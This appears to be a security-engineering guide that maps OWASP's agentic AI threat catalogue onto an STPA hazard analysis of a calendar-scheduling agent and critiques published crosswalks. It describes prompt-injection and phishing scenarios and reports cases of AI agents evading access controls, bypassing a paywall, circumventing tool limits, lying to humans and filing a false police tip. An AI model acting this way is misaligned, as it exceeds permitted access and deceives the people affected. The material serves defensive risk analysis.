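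An empty row can mean that the threat is irrelevant to this agent or that the team has left a loss off its list. The team has to find out which is true and record the answer.

### Five outcomes

| What the team finds | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the part that the threat acts on | Records the assumption | T12: the agent works with no other agent |
| Somebody would suffer a loss that isn't on the list | Adds the loss | T15: the agent misleads the user into paying a fraudster |
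| The threat weakens a safeguard, feedback or evidence | Links the threat to whatever it weakens | T8: nobody can find out who received a leaked email |
| The entry names the unsafe behaviour itself | Merges the entry with the unsafe action and looks for the cause | T7: the agent shares private details to settle a conflict faster |
| The loss is real, but the team decides not to address it | Records who accepted it and why | T4: an attacker wastes computing that the company pays for |

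Neither OWASP nor STPA prescribes this procedure, although Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to document their assumptions and any losses they exclude. The team should apply it to each scenario, because scenarios under the same entry can have different outcomes. For example, an attacker using T15 (Human Manipulation) could talk the user into approving a leak, which is L1, or into paying a fraudster, which is neither L1 nor L2.

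The simplest case is a threat that needs something the system lacks. T11 needs an agent that runs code, and T12 to T14 need several agents. A good record gives a condition, such as "T11 does not apply while no tool runs code that the model has written", so that a developer who later adds such a tool knows which entry to reopen. The team should still read a threat's scenarios before ruling it out. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T11, an attacker uses ambiguously worded commands to trick an email agent into giving away sensitive emails. An attacker could trick the calendar agent in much the same way without it running any code, so that scenario belongs with T2 and U1.

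The assumption about other agents also needs careful wording. The record should state only that the calendar agent exchanges no tasks with other agents, because it may well read their output, such as an invitation written by someone else's scheduling agent. T2 and T6 already cover text from outsiders, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

T7 (Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors) largely restates U1 and U2, so the team can merge it with them and note where it went. But some T7 scenarios don't fit. In one, an agent gets a person it hired to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated programs, by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment. The calendar agent might similarly email Bob that the user is ill so that he agrees to move a meeting. No private information leaks, because the illness is invented, and nobody misses the meeting. None of U1 to U4 describes this email, so the team has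 to ask whether the lie is itself a loss.

The last outcome is a decision, and a named person must be responsible for it. A team might ignore wasted computing because its supplier caps the monthly bill. The person who accepts a loss should either bear it or answer for the people who do. A product manager can accept a larger bill on the company's behalf, but has no standing to accept fraud losses on behalf of strangers.

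### Losses the team forgot

Threat scenarios are a good way to find losses missing from a hazard analysis because many of them have an obvious victim. Four of OWASP's scenarios, when adapted to the calendar agent, can harm somebody without causing L1 or L2.

| Scenario in the catalogue | Version for the calendar agent | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| T2: an attacker tricks a document system into mass-mailing malicious files | A hidden instruction makes the agent email a fake login page to a list of strangers | The recipients, who may lose money or accounts |
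| T4: an attacker triggers so many calls to outside services that the quota runs out and costs rise | A flood of invitations runs up charges for the language model | Whoever pays the bill |
| T9: an attacker acts under another user's identity, making that user liable | Someone with a stolen token sends a client an insulting email | The user, who gets the blame |
| T15: an attacker makes an assistant replace a supplier's bank details | The agent tells the user that a meeting room needs a deposit, paid to the attacker's account | The user, who loses the money |

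T2 and T4 have rows in the grid, and T9 has a link to H1, so a team that looked only at unmapped entries would miss three of the four cases.

The team forgot to list the phishing recipients as stakeholders. They don't use the agent and may never have met the user. The team listed the user from the start, but asked only about privacy and commitments, not money or reputation. So a gap can come from leaving out a stakeholder or from not asking about everything a listed stakeholder could lose.

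Adding two losses, "people lose money or access to their accounts" and "someone is held responsible for something they did not do", would cover all four cases. The team would then need hazards and unsafe actions that lead to these losses. U1 does not cover the phishing email because the message contains nothing private, and the privacy rule that Doshi and colleagues propose would let it through for the same reason. A suitable unsafe action would be "the agent calls `send_email` with a message the user did not authorise", which would also cover the lie to Bob. A full analysis should include these additions, but the worked example keeps its original two losses so that the twelve links still hold.

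### Missing records

T8 (Repudiation & Untraceability) is the hardest entry to place, because missing records can be a serious loss to one organisation and of no interest to another. It helps to ask whether a stakeholder would object to the missing records even if nothing else went wrong.

In OWASP's scenario of failed logging, a regulated firm that must keep complete records would face a penalty for missing ones even if its agent made every decision correctly. The team should therefore add a loss such as "the firm cannot show that it followed the rules". Alternatively, it could treat the incomplete records as a hazard and the penalty as the loss, with an audit as the worst-case environment. Either version works, provided the crosswalk shows that missing records are enough to cause the loss without an attack or a bad decision.

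If the calendar agent made every change the user wanted and sent every email to the right person, few users would mind that nobody kept a log. For a private calendar, T8 therefore keeps its link for hiding what happened but gets no loss of its own.

All three of OWASP's example threat models use T8 in this second way. Poor logging keeps the office copilot's owners from seeing an injection, an attacker erases the camera system's record of a break-in, and another attacker removes fraudulent claims from the expense agent's logs. In each case an attacker has already done something else that a stakeholder would object to.

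T8 hides less when other records exist. If the mail service keeps a copy of everything the agent sends, the user can find the leaking email without the agent's log. But the user may be unable to find out what the agent wrote into a calendar event and later deleted if the calendar keeps no old versions. T8 would then matter more for U2 than for U1, which the team would miss if it linked T8 only to L1.

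Missing records can also be a hazard where no regulator is involved. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to AI-assisted tools for safety analysis, and the hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call and two documents attributed to different model versions without anyone noticing. This classification is reasonable because engineers rely on the tool's output when they decide whether something is safe, and a reviewer who can't trace a conclusion has little reason to trust it, even if it is right.

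However, more logging is not always better. A log with the full text of each email would also contain the dentist's appointment, and H1 would occur as soon as a support engineer could open the log. For most purposes, the calendar agent's log needs to include only each email's recipient, time and related event.

### How contributors rank untraceability

Version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP's system for scoring the severity of agentic risks, reports a December 2025 survey in which contributors to the system ranked its ten core risks. They put access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. Untraceability and cascading failures ranked lower on average.

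According to OWASP, contributors' explanations for the ranking suggest that they saw untraceability as a compounding or downstream risk, which becomes severe after something else has failed, and did not consider its impact low in absolute terms. This supports linking T8 to other scenarios by default. The AIVSS table that matches these risks to the agentic Top 10 also lists untraceability only as a secondary match.

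The survey is weak evidence of how the risks rank for any particular agent. The respondents had helped to develop the framework, and they ranked the risks without a particular system or stakeholder in mind. Their average scores for the ten risks spanned only 31% of the possible range, so a different group could easily produce a different order. A bank's compliance officer, for example, might well put untraceability first.

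AIVSS also includes a worked score for untraceability. In its scenario, a development flaw leaves logs missing or wrong across several agents running in parallel. The calculation starts with CVSS, a general standard for rating software vulnerabilities, which gives the flaw 5.3 out of 10. The only impact counted is a low one on integrity, because the logs are incomplete but nothing leaks and the system keeps running. AIVSS then adds an amount for features that make agents riskier:

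(10 − 5.3) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 2.96

The 0.65 is the average score of ten features, such as autonomy and access to tools, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The 0.97 reflects how well developed the available attacks are. The total is 8.3, which counts as high severity.

This calculation leaves out a regulator's penalty, which may be the main loss from T8. It also counts the missing logs twice, once in the starting score and again under "opacity", a feature that gets the maximum because nobody can observe what the agents did. With opacity at zero, the total would be 7.8.

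The worked scores rank untraceability second from the bottom, much as the survey does. Goal manipulation comes last with 7.1, although contributors ranked it near the top. Its scenario is mild, with an online assistant giving inaccurate answers. Scores like these depend heavily on the chosen scenario, so a calendar team that wants to know whether missing records matter would learn more by asking the user.

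### "Loss of security"

Someone might object that this sorting is unnecessary because the team could add "loss of security" to its list of losses. Every threat entry would then match a loss, leaving no empty rows to explain.

That is true, but the new column would not help the team tell the threats apart or choose a fix. A threat is by definition something that undermines security, so every threat that applied to the agent would have a mark there. Leveson and Thomas warn against a similar mistake with hazards. An analyst who writes "aircraft experiences an unsafe state" has used "unsafe", the word the hazard was supposed to define, and is likely to struggle with the rest of the analysis and miss important cases. They recommend stating the actual condition, such as two aircraft flying too close together.

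The question used for T8 also applies here. Suppose an attacker could have steered the calendar agent but never did, and nothing leaked or changed. If the user objects only because of what might have happened, they are objecting to losses already on the list, so "loss of security" doesn't need its own entry.

A user might find it intolerable that a stranger had access to their calendar, even if the stranger never looked at it. The team can cover this by adding a specific loss, such as "someone gains access to the user's account without permission". This is narrower than "loss of security" because it would match a stolen token but not a flood of confirmation prompts.

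People find it hard to imagine an attack without consequences, so their answers to this question may be about the consequences. The question can also turn up objections too minor to pursue. For example, sixty harmless confirmation prompts would waste the user's time, which makes T10 a cause of loss even when every approval is correct. A team could reasonably record that loss and leave it out of scope.

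Padding can also come from trying to be thorough. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 stakeholders, they arrived at 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising.

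Hong and colleagues say the exercise helped them find hazards they would not have thought of otherwise, such as the chatbot sending people to ecologically sensitive areas or recommending trails in dangerous conditions. But the final list also includes the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance. Nobody would object to that if the recommendations were good and users were happy, so it is a missing control, much like T8 for a private calendar. Other items, such as "lack of personalization", merely restate a value in the negative.

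Fifty hazards is also far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas suggest as a rough maximum before analysts group them. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three, including the missing dashboard. They present the work as an illustration and leave developers to judge which hazards are relevant. Generating candidates with a language model takes little effort, but people still have to decide which of them matter, and that takes longer as the list grows.

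### General lists of harms

A team could also look for missing losses in a published list of harms. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists at least 66 kinds of harm in eleven categories. It also lists possible victims, including living individuals, companies, animals, ecosystems and democratic norms.

They suggest using the list in two directions. An analyst can start with a harm in a particular system and find the matching items, or go through the list and ask whether each item could occur in the system. The second direction is meant to reveal harms nobody has named. In their example, a university uses AI to grade essays, and the usual checks cover data quality, bias and security. Going through the list also brings up students' stress at judgements they can't understand and a loss of trust in the university's credentials.

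For the calendar agent, the list would have revealed both forgotten losses, since it includes fraud and scams, loss of money, and loss of trust and social standing. It also separates medical, social and financial privacy, which could prompt the team to ask the user about each instead of treating "private" as one category. A regulated firm would find "Legal and Regulatory Harm" in the list and might realise that T8 matters in itself.

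The list also has no item for a missed meeting, although missed commitments are one of the calendar agent's two original losses. The team would have to cover this loss indirectly, for example through harm to health if the user missed a hospital appointment. The item "Exposure to cyberattack" is "loss of security" under another name, and most of the environmental and infrastructure items have nothing to do with a calendar.

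Khan and Prithula report that their list covers the harms in more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents. They also tried it on the harms in 16 major works of science fiction, and checked whether removing any category would leave some harms impossible to express. These tests assess coverage, but they don't show whether a team with the list finds more of the losses that matter than a team that talks to its stakeholders.

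Some losses won't come up when stakeholders are asked. The people who will receive a phishing email can't be asked because nobody knows in advance who they are, and a user who has never seen the computing bill is unlikely to mention it. A list of harms or a set of threat scenarios can fill these gaps. But only the user can say that the dentist's appointment is private and lunch with Bob is not, or that missing a particular meeting would be a disaster.

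The team should probably talk to stakeholders first, so that a long list doesn't shape their answers. It can then look for gaps, starting with the catalogue's scenarios because it has to read those anyway. For each new candidate loss, the team should ask someone who would bear it, or who can speak for those who would, whether they would object to it if nothing else went wrong.

If this leaves too many losses, the team can consider which ones it could reverse. Khan and Prithula rank financial harms as the easiest to reverse, since compensation can often repair them, and describe damage to reputation as difficult to undo fully. A company could therefore leave an inflated computing bill out of scope with less regret than a disclosure about someone's health, because compensation would not make the information private again.

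## Hazards that no threat entry covers

The catalogue's scenarios helped the calendar agent's team find losses it had forgotten, but the team also has to look for harmful actions that the catalogue doesn't cover. An uncovered unsafe action is an unsafe control action with no link to any threat entry. The worked table has one, U4, in which the agent emails attendees before an update is final. The other three unsafe actions each have at least three links, but they can also happen by accident, which the marks in the table don't show.

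### The appointment disclosure

The motivating example in Doshi and colleagues' work has no attacker. A user adds an event called "STD treatment appointment" to the calendar for 12 to 1 pm the next day. The agent finds an hour-long work meeting with Bob at 12 and asks whether to move it to 3 pm. The user agrees. The agent moves the meeting and notifies the user's colleagues in an email that includes details of the appointment.

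The user wrote the event's title, the tools worked, and the agent had permission for every call. A filter for malicious text would have found nothing to remove. The user approved a new time for the meeting, but the approval request didn't mention an email.

The disclosure is also hard to prevent by listing sensitive fields. Doshi and colleagues' requirement lets notification emails include an event's title. This is harmless for the meeting with Bob, because he attends it, but the appointment's title is private. A rule therefore has to depend on which event the text came from, as their privacy rule does by treating event details as hidden from non-attendees.

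They also consider having a second language model check each outgoing email, but somebody would have to anticipate the problem first, and the checker could miss a sensitive title or block harmless messages. Another suggestion is to mask unrelated events before the agent composes the email. The agent needs the whole calendar to find a conflict, but not to tell Bob about a new time. Masking by software outside the model would help against both careless disclosures and injected instructions.

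The worked table links four threats to this kind of email (U1). The closest is T10, but that attack takes dozens of prompts, and in Doshi and colleagues' case one prompt was enough. A team could deal with the attacker's part in all four scenarios and still have an agent that tells colleagues about a medical appointment.

### An email sent too early

In the example of U4, the agent announces a meeting for three o'clock and then has to move it to four because Bob is busy. An attendee who reads only the first email turns up an hour early.

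U4 has no threat in the worked table because none of OWASP's 17 entries is about a correct command given at the wrong moment, so nothing prompted the team to write a scenario for one. T4 (Resource Overload) comes closest, since an overloaded agent may act late, but this email is sent too early. A hidden instruction could cause U4 by telling the agent to announce every change before checking it with anyone, and a team that wrote this down could link T6 to U4. The team would learn little from that link, because somebody who controls the agent's goals can do much worse than cause a brief mix-up, and the more likely cause is that the agent treats a proposed time as settled.

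The notification rule that prevents U3 can make U4 more likely, because it requires the agent to announce a provisional time as soon as it enters that time in the calendar. Doshi and colleagues also suggest that the agent could send each attendee the first email after an update without the user confirming that it is necessary, so the user may have no chance to stop it. A better constraint would require the agent to ask Bob whether four o'clock suits him, wait for his answer, update the meeting once and then notify everyone.

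A list of attacks describes actions by people, such as planting an instruction or stealing a token. Most of these leave visible evidence, like odd text in an invitation or an unfamiliar address. But an email sent too early has the right recipients, harmless contents and a time that matched the calendar when the agent wrote it, and an email that was never sent leaves even less evidence. To notice either problem, an analyst has to know what should have happened and when, which STPA makes analysts ask about every command.

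### Omissions inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues list 22 unsafe control actions in their analysis of a coding agent at an AI company. Seven are commands that a controller needed to give and didn't, and eight are commands given too early or too late. Only the remaining seven are commands that the controller should not have given at all.

One of the omissions, UCA-3.1, is that an engineer leaves the agent's permissions unchanged when they exceed what its task requires. OWASP's T3 (Privilege Compromise) covers an attacker who exploits badly managed permissions, but the engineer's omission comes earlier. Carlucci and colleagues trace it to five general causes, none of which requires an attacker. For example, tightening the permissions may have a downside for the engineer, or the usual monitoring screen may not display them. Even if the engineer tightens them, the agent may keep its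 old access through a token issued before the change.

In UCA-4.3a, a timing error, the safety team shuts down an agent instance only after it has produced harmful output. This may happen because the team's approval procedure is slow, or because the warning sits in a queue or gets lost among routine data. Routine data can therefore have the same effect as a T10 attack, even when nobody is trying to overwhelm the reviewers.

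UCA-7.2, in which the agent doesn't run shell commands that its task needs, is less convincing. Carlucci and colleagues link it to two hazards: safeguards that don't match the model's capabilities, and tasks beyond those for which the company has validated the model. Neither hazard obviously follows from the omission, and many such failures would only leave some work unfinished. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, did not confirm that the hazards occur in practice, and deliberately did not rank them. A team should treat a table like this as a list of candidates, since the method can generate omissions that aren't dangerous.

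People perform five of the seven control actions in the analysis, which partly explains why a catalogue of attacks on agents would miss so much of it. The calendar agent's U1 to U4 cover only what the agent does or fails to do. If the team also analysed the user as a controller, it could add "the user does not reject an email that mentions the dentist". T10 would be one cause, and another would be that the user has seen a hundred good emails and no longer checks them.

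Carlucci and colleagues also describe a pattern in which an agent that meets a restriction finds another route, possibly defeating a safety control in the process. Anthropic published real examples of this in October 2026.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions its model Claude took while the company was testing or using it. Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The company considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

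Anthropic groups the actions into four categories, and none of its descriptions includes an outside attacker. The table compares each category with the OWASP entry that looks most similar.

| What Claude did | Similar entry | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | In T11 an attacker gets code to run through the agent, but here the agent exploited the flaw |
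| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have | T2 Tool Misuse | No attacker steered the agent |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | T3 Privilege Compromise | The agent got past the access control itself |
| Used URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool | T2 Tool Misuse | The agent evaded a limit on its own tool without an attacker |

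T7 (Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors) matches all four better if the team uses OWASP's summary definition, under which an agent takes harmful or disallowed actions to reach its objective. It fits the software flaw, the gated data and the URL shorteners well, because in each case Claude got past a barrier to pursue its objective.

The case of a submitted web form is less clear. On 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide that had a police tip form, and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named there. The page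 contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but they did not prohibit the use of forms in general.

The tip was harmful, or could have been, but the instructions did not clearly forbid it. The invented sighting also resembles T5 (Cascading Hallucination Attacks), but it did not spread, because the police system flagged it as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. T7 does not cover the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which Philadelphia police called "unacceptable". The delay was a separate failure by the people overseeing the agent, much like the late shutdown in Carlucci and colleagues' table.

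A case reported later that month resembles the gated data. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) refers to "voter data". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* (Kanchwala) reports that Claude requested a token to query a dashboard of aggregate vote counts, which normally cost a fee, and that it did not access or change any registration records. The difference wouldn't affect a link to T7, because the agent got round the same barrier. It matters to a hazard analyst because unpaid access to vote totals costs somebody a fee, while access to registration records could violate voters' privacy.

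Anthropic's instructions for the web-page task, like a list of attacks, covered only what their writer had thought of. An analyst who treated "submit a form" as a control action would have had to ask when submitting one is unsafe, and a false report to a public service is a plausible answer. But that answer is easier to see in hindsight, and the analyst would also have had to think of the police as stakeholders. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This prevents all four kinds of action on outside websites during evaluations, whatever leads the model to attempt them, but it also rules out any test that needs the live web.

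### How much T5, T7 and ASI10 cover

OWASP's descriptions of T5, T7 and ASI10 already allow for an agent that goes wrong without an attacker, as the Replit agent did. They cover most of what Claude did. A team that had read T7 carefully would have known that an agent might get round a restriction without anyone telling it to.

The mapping works less well for the calendar agent. The appointment disclosure isn't T5, because what the agent disclosed was true. The agent also didn't break a restriction to reach its goal or depart from its purpose. It moved the meeting and told the attendees, as its developer intended, but it put too much in the email. T7 and ASI10 would cover this only if they covered every harmful mistake.

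If the agent wrongly thinks that three o'clock is final, U4 could count as T5 on the broad reading, which requires only a single mistaken belief. But the agent may know that the time is provisional and send the email anyway because the notification rule requires it. None of the three entries fits that case, because the fault is in the rule. They also don't fit the engineer who leaves permissions too broad, because they concern what agents do.

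The three entries therefore close much of the gap for agents that pursue a goal by unacceptable means, and some of it for agents that act on false beliefs. They leave out badly designed rules, omissions by the people in charge, and ordinary misjudgements about what is private. A team could stretch T7 to include everything an agent does wrong, but every unsafe action would then link to T7, and the links would not help anyone find a cause.

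### What coverage scores measure

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) measured how well 16 security frameworks cover threats to multi-agent systems. They wrote an 86-chapter description of such systems and used generative AI to find about 1,700 candidate threats in it. A certified specialist in agentic AI reviewed the candidates. They organised the risks into 193 main threats in nine categories and scored each framework against those threats on a three-point scale.

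OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage overall, at 65.3%, and for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office had the highest coverage for development and operation. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

The 65.3% figure does not seem to be the share of threats that OWASP covers. If it were, OWASP would cover more than half of the threats in at least one category, but Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. The two results would be compatible if the scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96, just below the 2 that Nguyen and colleagues treat as the minimum to expect. With this scoring, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. If no coverage counted as zero, OWASP would get 48%.

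Neither percentage applies directly to the calendar agent, which works alone. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to explain how each threat differed from known risks to single AI models, so the list favours problems that arise between agents.

Non-determinism (1.231) and data leakage (1.340) have the lowest average scores of any category across all the frameworks. They are also the two categories closest to the appointment disclosure, in which the model included a private detail that it might have left out on another run. This suggests that the frameworks may be weak on accidents, but it is weak evidence because attacks can also cause data leaks.

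Some of the 193 threats don't need an attacker. In one, an approval screen oversimplifies an operation, so people approve it without seeing the risk. For example, "Update customer record" might hide a direct change to a live database. The calendar agent's question about 3 pm has a similar flaw, because it mentions the new time but not the email. Other entries describe only the hostile version of a problem. In one, an attacker might submit a dangerous request on a Friday, knowing that it will be approved automatically after two hours and that nobody will be at work until Monday. A colleague's mistaken request would also be approved, but a framework could get full marks for this entry without considering that case.

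Coverage of threats differs from coverage of hazards because the score counts only listed threats. A framework could cover all 193 threats and still do nothing about U4, which has no threat linked to it. Counting the unsafe actions in the worked table instead would give 75%, because three of the four have linked threats, but this would not solve the problem. U1 would count as covered even though the agent could still disclose the appointment by accident.

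To measure its coverage of hazards, the team has to count loss scenarios, including those that match no threat entry. For each unsafe action, it can ask how the action might happen without an attacker, record the scenario with the threat field empty, and check whether any constraint would interrupt it. The appointment disclosure would then have its own record under U1, next to the scenario for T6, and Doshi and colleagues' privacy rule could interrupt both. The record for U4 would stay open until the team required the agent to settle a time with the attendees before updating the calendar.

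## Published crosswalks and how far to trust them

Writing loss scenarios takes time, so a team might hope to copy some links from an existing crosswalk. OWASP has published several for agentic risks. Before reusing one, the team needs to know what it connects, what its links mean, and whether another analyst would have made the same links.

### What OWASP's crosswalks connect

Version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agentic risks, contains a table that maps the agentic Top 10 to AIVSS's ten core risks.

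| Top 10 entry | Primary AIVSS risk | Secondary AIVSS risks |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Goal manipulation | Memory manipulation; critical systems |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | Tool misuse | Multi-agent exploitation; critical systems |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Access control | Impersonation; untraceability |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply chain | Tool misuse; multi-agent exploitation |
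| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Tool misuse | Access control; critical systems |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Memory manipulation | Goal manipulation; cascading failures |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Multi-agent exploitation | Access control; impersonation |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Cascading failures | Multi-agent exploitation; memory manipulation |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Impersonation | Goal manipulation; access control |
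| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Access control | Untraceability; goal manipulation |

Every entry has one primary link and two secondary links, so the table marks 30 of 100 possible pairs. This even pattern probably comes more from the format than from the risks. ASI09 fits poorly because AIVSS has no core risk about people trusting an agent too much. The table gives impersonation as the primary match, but no one is impersonated when a tired user approves an email from the calendar agent that leaks information.

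Untraceability and insecure interaction with critical systems are never primary. For untraceability, this is because the Top 10 has no entry about missing logs. Another table in the same document maps the AIVSS risks to the seven layers of MAESTRO, a Cloud Security Alliance reference architecture for agents, and lists untraceability as a primary risk in two of them. "Primary" therefore describes how well two lists match, and a team should not use it to rank risks.

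The links also differ in meaning. OWASP explains that a Top 10 entry may align with an AIVSS risk, overlap with it or derive from it, but the table doesn't record which. ASI02 and its primary match are nearly the same risk, with nearly the same name. ASI10 is linked to access control as effect to cause, because AIVSS treats a rogue agent as the result of failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement. OWASP also says the Top 10 is largely based on the AIVSS risks, so the close fit between the lists is not independent evidence for either.

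OWASP's *AIUC-1* crosswalk (May 2026) maps the agentic Top 10 to the requirements of AIUC-1, a standard against which auditors can assess AI agents. It runs in both directions, so a company that follows the standard can see which threats its controls address, and a reader of the Top 10 can look up controls. It also names eight areas where the standard may need new or stronger requirements, including agent identity, runtime containment (limits on what a running agent can reach) and supply chain attestation (proof of where components came from). AIVSS has a separate crosswalk to AIUC-1. Linking that crosswalk to the Top 10 through the AIVSS table could create false links, as multiplying the calendar agent's tables did, so the direct crosswalk is safer.

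OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released in September, is much larger. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and publications from NIST and the standards body ISO.

### Where they stop

None of these crosswalks extends to losses. The AIVSS table ends at classes of weakness, and the other two end at requirements or controls. AIVSS's standard format for reporting findings includes a risk category and a severity score, but no field for a loss or for the person who would suffer it. The score reflects technical impact, such as a breach of confidentiality, but it could be the same whether the breach exposes the dentist's appointment or lunch with Bob.

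Every gap in the AIUC-1 crosswalk is a threat for which the standard's requirements seem too weak, so an unsafe action with no threat entry, such as U4, can't be listed as a gap.

These crosswalks are more useful after a team has written its scenarios. If the calendar team has linked T8 to a leak that nobody could trace, the framework crosswalk could help it find the logging controls its company already has to follow. The team still has to check each control against the scenario, because a control that OWASP maps to prompt injection might do nothing about the appointment disclosure.

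### What a link can record

Scarfone and colleagues define four ready-made styles of mapping. The examples in the last column are for the calendar agent or OWASP's lists.

| Style | What a link records | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | Two items are related | Point from T2 to further reading on tool permissions |
| Supportive | One item helps achieve the other, or they are identical, equivalent or contradictory | Connect a safeguard to the constraint it serves |
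| Set theory | One item equals, contains, falls within or overlaps the other | Compare T11 with ASI05 |
| Structural | One item is part of the other | Connect H1 to its sub-hazards |

A supportive link can also record whether the supporting item is one of several ways to achieve the other, a necessary part of it, or something that has to come first. For example, masking unrelated events is one way to keep private details out of emails, and confidentiality labels have to come before the privacy rule that relies on them.

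Set theory links need a rationale, since two items can match in one respect and differ in another. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST items about managing identities and credentials that are worded almost identically, except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". The two items only overlap if judged by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people. A third rationale, function, compares what happens when somebody carries out each item.

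By these definitions, the AIVSS table is a concept crosswalk that also marks how strong the links are. Scarfone and colleagues suggest putting primary and secondary relationships in separate mappings, which would at least keep readers from counting all 30 links equally. OWASP's summaries of its other two crosswalks don't mention relationship types. A team should treat those as concept crosswalks too, except where a row explains more.

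None of the four styles suits a crosswalk from threats to hazards, so the worked example uses its own link types. "Supports" comes closest to "causes", but no style can record that T10 removes a safeguard or that a stolen token bypasses the agent. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot map a technology's components to catalogued threats and countermeasures.

### How mappings age

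A crosswalk can become wrong when the catalogue it maps changes. OWASP's agentic taxonomy had 15 entries in its first version and has 17 in version 1.1. The old codes still work, but a crosswalk based on the first version has no row for T17 (Supply Chain Compromise), which accounts for three of the calendar agent's twelve links. A reader who didn't know which version the crosswalk used might think the team had considered supply chain attacks and dismissed them.

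Renumbering is a bigger problem. OWASP's list for LLM applications gives each risk a code based on its rank, and the ranking changed in 2026, so some codes now refer to different risks. The table combines the 2025 order from Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* with the 2026 order reported by SC Media.

| Code | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
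| LLM03 | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

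Only the first two codes kept their meaning. ReversingLabs notes that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, which pushed supply chain and poisoning risks down. The agentic taxonomy still uses the 2025 codes and compares T2 (Tool Misuse) with excessive agency, which was LLM06. A reader who looks up LLM06 in the new edition will instead find unbounded consumption, which is closer to T4 (Resource Overload), and might then limit how many calls the agent can make rather than what it has permission to do. Both numberings will probably stay in use for some time, because older crosswalks remain online and OWASP says the new edition passed 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours.

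Writing "LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency" in full prevents this mistake, but it doesn't show when the scope of a risk has changed. For example, hidden context exposure seems to replace system prompt leakage, but it also covers tool schemas and policy information. When a new edition comes out, a team can map the old entries to the new ones with set theory links, which Scarfone and colleagues recommend for comparing successive versions of a document. The team then has to reopen only the rows whose threat has changed.

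Large crosswalks need more of this work. An earlier version of OWASP's framework crosswalk, described on pkgstats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* page, covered 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks, or 820 combinations. The September release has 1,275 combinations, and a new edition of any source list or framework can affect many of them.

### Agreement between analysts

Suppose analysts A and B separately fill in a grid like the calendar agent's, with six threats and four unsafe actions. They mark the same 8 of the 24 cells and leave the same 10 empty. A alone marks another 4, and B alone marks another 2. Their agreement is therefore 18/24 = 0.75.

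Some of this agreement could be luck. A marked 12 cells and B marked 10. If each had scattered the same number of marks at random, both would mark a given cell with probability 12/24 × 10/24 ≈ 0.21, and both would leave it empty with probability 12/24 × 14/24 ≈ 0.29. They would therefore agree on about half of the cells. Cohen's kappa measures how far the analysts got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

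(0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa also depends on which cells are in the grid. Suppose A and B add the other eleven OWASP entries and both leave all 44 new cells empty. Agreement rises to 62/68, or 0.91, and kappa rises to 0.68, but the analysts agree on no additional links. They still share only 8 of the 14 links that at least one of them marked. A team should also report this share of links, because otherwise a crosswalk with many irrelevant threats will look more reliable than it is.

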